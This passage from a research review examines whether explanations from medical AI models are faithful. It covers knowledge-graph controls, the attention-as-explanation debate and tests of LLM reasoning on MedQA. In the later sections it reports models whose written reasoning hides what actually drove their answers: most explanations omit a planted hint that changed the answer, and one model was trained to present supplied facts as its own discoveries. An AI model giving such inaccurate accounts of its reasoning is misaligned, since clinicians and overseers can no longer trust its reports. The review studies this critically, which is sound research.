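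Levy, Larey and colleagues (2026) provide a better-matched control in *VANDAM*. They continued training DNA language models, which learn by predicting missing or upcoming parts of a sequence, and also trained them to predict six physical properties of each stretch of DNA, such as how curved it is and how easily its two strands separate.

In one control, the researchers shuffled the table that gives the shape of each five-letter piece of DNA and recalculated the properties from it. The exercise kept the same form and spread of values, but the values no longer belonged to the right sequences. In a second control, the model predicted generic statistics, such as how compressible a sequence is. The researchers then tested one of their four models on eight tasks, including distinguishing harmful from harmless genetic variants. Mean AUROC, multiplied by 100, was 63.8 with the real properties, 60.5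 without the exercise, 60.4 with generic statistics and 59.1 with the shuffled table. The additional exercise therefore helped only when it contained real biology.

### Why the results differ

One difference is whether training rewards using the knowledge. Levy and colleagues also supplied physical properties as extra inputs, without training the model to predict them. When the model trained only on DNA sequences, the mean AUROC was 60.5 with or without these inputs. When it also trained on labelled biological tasks, the same kind of input raised the mean AUROC from 63.0 to 64.2. They argue that a model can ignore an input unless using it helps with the training task.

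Random facts may do little harm if the model can ignore them, as Fu and colleagues found. If the design builds the knowledge into every prediction, false facts can make the model perform worse than it would with no added knowledge. This happened with the shuffled drug graph, with GRAM's random ancestors, and when Levy and colleagues made their model predict false properties.

Random knowledge can also help by acting as regularisation, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training examples. Fu and colleagues compare random facts to data augmentation, in which researchers slightly alter the training data so that a model learns more general patterns. This might explain why noise appeared to raise K-BERT's F1 from 92.5 to 93.8. However, they took the 92.5, the score without added facts, from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for some of the gain.

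The amount of relevant training data also matters. The drug graph helped with new chemical structures, but when the researchers split the drugs at random, so that many test drugs resembled training ones, all the models scored about 0.69. In KAT-GNN, the ontology helped more with sparse diagnoses than with detailed laboratory results. But even when Raman and colleagues trained their recommenders on only 20% or 40% of the usual data, the models didn't depend on the correct relations.

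A model may also have learned the facts already, or have the same information in another form. This is probably why PrimeKG didn't help recent language models with medical exam questions, while a graph of invented facts helped them greatly. Hays and Richardson (2026) estimate in *RAG-GNN* that a network of interacting proteins and a set of documents about them shared 95.6% of their information about the proteins' functions. Retrieving documents still improved the grouping of proteins by function, and random retrieval made it worse, so even a small amount of new information can matter.

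Finally, the facts have to be relevant to the task. People wrote the CommonsenseQA questions using ConceptNet, and corrupting ConceptNet removed its benefit on CommonsenseQA but not on OpenBookQA. Sometimes matching the data to the right entities matters more than the links between them. In *Cross-Domain Feature Expansion for Tabular Medical Data via Knowledge Graphs Injection* (2026), deleting half the links in a biomedical graph barely changed the model's error, while deleting a fifth of the nodes raised it noticeably.

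These explanations fit the results, but the studies differ in all these respects at once. To separate the explanations, researchers could keep one clinical model and one graph, vary the number of training patients and the relevance of the facts, and compare each combination with a matched random graph.

### From accuracy to explanation

An explanation such as "high risk, because septicaemia can cause organ failure" implies that this fact affected the prediction. If the prediction stays the same when every fact in the graph is false, the explanation is wrong, however sensible it sounds. A model whose explanations cite medical knowledge therefore needs to pass a corruption test. Researchers should compare individual predictions as well as accuracy, because equally accurate sets of predictions can still differ for many patients.

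A retraining control, in which a copy of the model is trained on random facts, gives less direct evidence of whether the original uses the real ones. If the copy is just as accurate, the original may still be using the real facts, but its accuracy is no longer a reason to believe that it does.

A model can pass these tests and still produce unfaithful explanations. Suppose that scrambling the graph changes the predictions for 60 of 1,000 patients and lowers accuracy, so the model passes. If its explanations cite a fact from the graph for all 1,000 patients, 940 of them cite knowledge that made no difference to the prediction. For the other 60, the test doesn't identify which fact mattered.

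The model may also use a fact differently from how a person would read it. RippleNet's scores depended on which items were linked, but not on the names of the relations. A medical model of this kind might use the link between diabetes and septicaemia without using "raises the risk of". It would then make the same prediction if the relation were "treats", so only part of the printed fact would describe what the model used.

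The drug-response network shows how an unfaithful explanation could look convincing. With real knowledge, 98.8% of its attention passed through proteins. Passigan and colleagues interpret this as biological reasoning, because drugs act mainly on proteins. When they replaced the embeddings of everything except drugs and cells with random numbers, the score fell to 0.572, but most of the attention still passed through proteins. The pattern probably reflects which nodes are linked to drugs in the graph, so it isn't good evidence that the network used what it had learned about those proteins.

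## Whether the explanations are faithful and useful to clinicians

Many of the explanations described so far are attention weights labelled with medical terms. KAME shows weights over disease categories, GraphCare over the nodes of a patient's graph, and DG-Viz over the neighbours of a diagnosis. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a prediction, and several of their experiments used hospital records.

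### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties that faithful attention weights should have. Inputs with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained recurrent networks with attention on many kinds of text, including discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The two hospital tasks were to recognise patients with a diabetes code and to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

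For the first property, they measured how much the output changed when they removed a word, and how sensitive it was to small changes in the word's representation. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the hospital tasks, the average tau was between 0.38 and 0.47. A tau of 0.4 means the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

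Agreement with the sensitivity measure was much higher, at 0.68 to 0.81, in a simpler network that processes each word separately. A recurrent network carries information from word to word before it applies attention, so the weight on one word also applies to information from other words.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

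The invented patient shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network multiplies each code's score by its attention weight and adds up the results:

| Code | Score | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septicaemia | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Palliative care | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Diabetes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Both sets of weights give a risk of death of 0.86, but one explains it by septicaemia and the other by palliative care. The score for septicaemia might also be high only because the network has mixed in information from the neighbouring palliative care code. Deleting the palliative care code would then lower both scores, although its original weight was only 0.2.

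### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on rankings but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had produced those weights separately for each text, by random shuffling or an automated search. In a real model, a trained component computes the weights, and nobody had shown that it would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only possible one.

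"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention. Setting all the attention weights equal lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. It made almost no difference on two sets of news articles. The paper excluded those sets from the debate over attention, because attention can hardly explain the predictions of a model that works as well without it.

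They then copied the attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. For comparison, they also copied weights from another recurrent model, which they had trained to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. The table shows the simple network's F1 on the two hospital tasks.

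| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Copied from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Copied from the alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights were far more useful than the alternatives, which is good evidence that they weren't arbitrary. For anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well, so this test gives no reason to prefer the original explanation.

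Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained each model from eight random starts. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied considerably between runs. P-NET's pathway scores also varied between runs.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Attention weights often contain information about which words tend to matter for a task, but a high weight on a word in one patient's record is weak evidence that the word determined that patient's prediction.

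### Attention over clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the original tests on longer records, averaging 2,600 to 3,900 words and symbols per patient. The records came from MIMIC-III and from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. The study also replaced the attention weights of trained models with weights from a logistic regression, which reflect how strongly each word predicts the outcome by itself. The scores are AUROC.

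| Task | Recurrent network | With attention | With replaced weights | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

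Attention clearly improved the recurrent network, but its weights agreed only modestly with the words' sensitivity scores, with an average tau of 0.24 to 0.49. In most cases, the researchers could also change the weights without changing the prediction. They concluded that treating attention weights as explanations is unwarranted. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here, because the researchers again changed the weights without retraining the rest of the model.

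The last column may matter more to a hospital than the debate. A logistic regression on word counts scored within 0.01 of the attention model on every task, and its predictions can be explained exactly because each word's contribution is its count multiplied by a fixed weight.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention for faithful importance scores when methods designed to measure the influence of inputs already exist. Attention can still be a useful first clue. In Zheng and Tseng's study, the disease sequences with the most attention influenced predictions more than random sequences did, but a deletion test was needed to establish this.

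### Readable names on the weights

Models that use medical knowledge assign attention weights to concepts such as "septicaemia" instead of to fragments of text. Clinicians find these names much easier to read, but the names usually play no part in the computation. For example, a program might display "septicaemia, 0.6" beside a prediction of death. If somebody swapped the display labels for septicaemia and wrist fracture, the network would compute the same weights and the same risk, but a doctor would reject the explanation.

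Clinicians need an accurate label to tell which input a weight belongs to. But the label makes an explanation more plausible without making the weight more faithful, so a sensible label can make an uninformative weight look like a medical reason.

In graph models, a node's label can describe its embedding even less accurately than in text models, because the embedding also contains information from the node's neighbours. A weight on the node for septicaemia therefore also applies to the information from its neighbours.

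*This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022) evaluates plausibility and faithfulness separately. For sepsis, its model gave the most attention to words such as "hypotension", "fever" and "lactate", and the researchers checked plausibility by recording how each word relates to the disease. They measured faithfulness by masking the most highlighted words and recording how the model's performance changed.

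Attention may not even affect users the way its supporters expect. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded from their experiments that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even for these tasks.

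### What clinicians preferred

Written explanations are easier to judge than weights, and researchers often ask clinicians to rate them. Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, report some of the most favourable ratings. Their model uses the diagnosis codes from one hospital visit to predict whether a patient will have each of ten diseases at the next visit.

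For each disease, GPT-4o selected up to eight relevant diagnoses and up to five short paths through PrimeKG that connect them to the disease. A language model then wrote step-by-step reasoning for each training patient, and the researchers discarded reasoning that reached the wrong conclusion. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on the rest.

Two raters, a professor of medicine and an MD/PhD student, compared the graph-guided model with the original LLaMA on 115 cases. They preferred the graph-guided model for clarity in 96.5% of cases, for its choice of evidence in 94.8% and for medical correctness in 98.3%. In a second comparison, both raters judged the same 55 cases to check whether they agreed. The paper reports no agreement figures, printing only the symbols $\kappa_{\text{clar}}$, $\kappa_{\text{cov}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{corr}}$ where the three values of Cohen's kappa should be.

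The choice of comparison model is a bigger problem. The original LLaMA was used without the graph or any training on the task, so the raters' preference could be due to either the graph or the training. Wang and colleagues had already trained a suitable comparison model on filtered reasoning without the graph, but they didn't show its output to the raters. The table compares the three models on test data after training on 1,000 visits.

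| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 0.471 | 0.560 | 0.333 |
| Trained without the graph | 0.861 | 0.664 | 0.436 |
| Trained with the graph | 0.854 | 0.700 | 0.406 |

The graph improved AUROC but slightly lowered accuracy and F1. Training produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy, and it may also account for nearly all of the raters' preference.

The raters also saw each patient's true outcome beside the two predictions, and the competing model was wrong about half the time on the test data. The definition of medical correctness included consistency with the outcome, so a rater could prefer the graph-guided model simply because its prediction was right.

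The training method is another reason to doubt that the explanations are faithful. As with KARE, the model that wrote LLaMA's training examples already had the correct answer. It was also told to use the graph's paths "naturally as if you discovered them yourself" and not to mention that it had received them.

Wang and colleagues also applied their model to 36,611 patients with type 2 diabetes at Emory Healthcare, to predict heart disease and stroke within a year. They describe its explanations for these patients as more clinically plausible than the original model's. But the AUROC was only 0.53, barely better than guessing, so even plausible explanations of its predictions are of little use.

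### Four physicians and no rival

KPI predicts a disease from a patient's own description of their symptoms. In *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn disease descriptions into a knowledge graph, then computed an embedding for each disease from the graph. KPI compares the patient's text with these embeddings and chooses the closest match.

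Four licensed physicians rated the system's explanations for 60 cases on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.3 for medical soundness, 4.1 for fit with the patient's description and 4.2 for clarity. The researchers don't report how closely the physicians agreed with one another. The physicians also didn't rate explanations from any other system, so we can't tell whether a language model without the graph would also have scored above 4.

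These explanations are also only weakly connected to the prediction. After KPI has chosen a disease, it retrieves the part of the graph that seems relevant to the patient and sends it, with the patient's text, to a separate language model that writes the explanation. KPI uses such patient graphs during training to improve its text embeddings, but not when it makes a prediction. Medical knowledge still enters the prediction through the disease embeddings.

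In the paper's example, KPI predicts pneumonia for a patient with a fever, a cough and a sore throat. The explanation includes the patient's symptoms, but also a link in the graph between pneumonia and chronic lung diseases such as COPD. The printed description of the patient doesn't mention chronic lung disease, so this general link isn't evidence that the patient has pneumonia.

KARE's raters also had no competing explanations to compare. In all three studies, high ratings show that a system can write text that medical readers find sensible, but none of the studies tested whether the text describes how the system made its prediction.

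A knowledge graph can also help check whether a model's claims are true. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, a program that splits a language model's answer into individual claims and looks for paths in the UMLS that support them. Its scores correlated better with clinicians' judgements than those of other automatic methods. Despite its name, FAITH measures whether claims are true, not whether they are faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, "septicaemia can cause organ failure" is true even if septicaemia had no effect on the model's answer.

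### Removing the reasons a model gives

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six language models and 150 questions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions. They used three measures:

- **Explanation stability** is the average similarity between the explanations a model gives when it receives the same question ten times, whether or not its answer stays the same.
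- **Causal faithfulness** is the share of cited concepts that change the answer when the researchers remove them from the question. If a model cites five concepts and two of the removals change its answer, it scores 0.4.
- **Perturbation stability** is the share of three reworded questions that receive the same answer as the original.

On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. Surprisingly, the score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398).

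| Model | Accuracy | Same answer when repeated | Causal faithfulness, correct answers | Causal faithfulness, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

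Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the overlap between their cited concepts averaged only 8.8%, so agreement on an answer did not guarantee shared reasons. The measures also ranked the models differently. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest causal faithfulness but the least stable explanations.

Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. This may be true, but their test can give a low score to a faithful explanation. Suppose a model adds one point each for fever, low blood pressure and a positive blood culture, and diagnoses septicaemia at two points or more. If a patient has all three, removing any one leaves two points and the same diagnosis. An explanation that cites all three therefore gets a causal faithfulness of zero, although the model used exactly those findings. The researchers acknowledge that such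 redundant clues can distort their score. Straightforward questions, which models tend to answer correctly, probably contain more of them.

The test can also give a high score to an unfaithful explanation, because some answers change by chance. If a model gives its usual answer in 70% of runs, two runs on the same question will disagree at least 42% of the time. If the removal test sampled answers in the same way, the score would be at least 0.42 even if nothing were removed. The results fit this concern, since causal faithfulness was higher where answers were less consistent, with a correlation of −0.47. On the questions where MedGemma's answers varied most, its score was 0.90.

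The paper's worked example raises the same doubt. It concerns a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the paper lists "DiGeorge syndrome" among the concepts whose removal changed the answer. But the model had inferred the syndrome, which the case as printed doesn't mention, so there was nothing to remove. A simple control would be to ask each unchanged question again and subtract the share of answers that change anyway. Without this control, the study shows that few cited concepts are individually necessary, but not that the reasons given for correct answers are less faithful than those for incorrect ones.

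### Hidden hints and corrupted reasoning

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) ran a similar removal test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 MedQA questions. Each model quoted part of the question as the basis for each step of its reasoning, and the researchers blacked out these quoted parts one at a time. About 10% of the removals changed the model's answer.

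They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a sign that the reasoning was unfaithful. But the two rates come from very different groups: for ChatGPT-5, the rate of helpful changes is based on the eight questions it had got wrong, and the rate of harmful changes on the 92 it had got right. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

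Another of their experiments gives much clearer evidence. The researchers added a hint to each question, stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of them. Since we know the hint changed the answers, redundant clues can't account for why most of the explanations left it out.

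Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models with 30 kinds of edit, such as reversing the severity of a condition or removing evidence. When an edit destroyed clinically meaningful information, both the written reasoning and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Accuracy did not change when the researchers corrupted the reasoning or when they didn't ask for any. These last two results suggest that the models could answer such questions without relying on their written reasoning.

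None of these experiments involved a knowledge graph, but similar tests would suit language models that use one, because a fact from a graph reaches the model as text in its prompt, just as a hint does. Researchers could remove each fact cited in an explanation, separately remove an uncited fact of similar length, and compare how much the predicted risk changes. Risk is a better measure than a yes-or-no answer because it can fall from 0.80 to 0.60 without changing the answer.

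*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed the available tests in October 2026 and called faithfulness the clearest gap. The only clinical study it identified that removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed was by Afolabi and colleagues. Studies by Bolla and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues narrow the gap, but they also use exam questions. No study in the review had run such a test on free-text reasoning about a patient's records over time, which is much closer to what KARE produces. The reviewers recommend measuring faithfulness through separate experiments, since no checklist applied to the text can show what caused the answer.

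### From preference to better decisions

A clinician can prefer an explanation without understanding the model any better. To test understanding, researchers could show doctors an explanation and ask them to predict what the model will do when the record changes. For the invented patient in the first section, a doctor who believed the explanation "septicaemia in a patient with diabetes" would wrongly expect the predicted risk to fall sharply if those two diagnoses were removed. The rating studies by Wang, Zhao and their colleagues did not ask doctors to make such predictions.

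Ease of understanding and medical quality can also conflict. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 health questions from the internet. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians found them more accurate and complete.

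The evaluations of GraphCare, KARE, KPI and Wang and colleagues' model did not test whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, since they did not compare decisions made with and without them. NeRD's study came closest. Experts judged skin lesions from NeRD's texts, but they saw no images, and the study had no condition without an explanation.

The nearest good evidence comes from a trial of another kind of explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 American hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see an AI model's predictions either alone or with the regions of the X-ray that had influenced the model highlighted.

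Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with explanations raised it by 4.4. The confidence intervals for these two gains overlapped widely, so the explanations may have added little or nothing.

Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too often in older patients. These predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice when a model was relying on the wrong thing, which was their purpose.

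Explanations based on medical knowledge might be more useful than highlighted images, because a sentence about a disease is easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But they could also make it harder to notice when a model relies on the wrong evidence. A clinician may spot the problem if the highlighted patch covers an irrelevant part of the image. A program that retrieves facts about pneumonia after the prediction would produce the same paragraph whether the model had relied on the lungs or on the patient's age. Concept leakage can hide such a shortcut in a similar way, because the explanation still names real findings.

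A trial could compare three groups of clinicians: one that sees only the prediction, one that also sees the facts the model used, and one that sees the prediction with equally fluent facts the model did not use. If the last two groups do equally well, any benefit from showing facts doesn't depend on faithfulness.

The trial would also have to report results separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors misdiagnose a patient when they reject a right prediction but not when they reject a wrong one. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept an extra tenth of both the right and the wrong predictions, they gain eight correct diagnoses and lose two. Their accuracy rises by six points, although they are no better at recognising the model's mistakes. At a hospital where the model is right about only 40 of 100 patients, doctors given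 the same explanation would gain four correct diagnoses and lose six.
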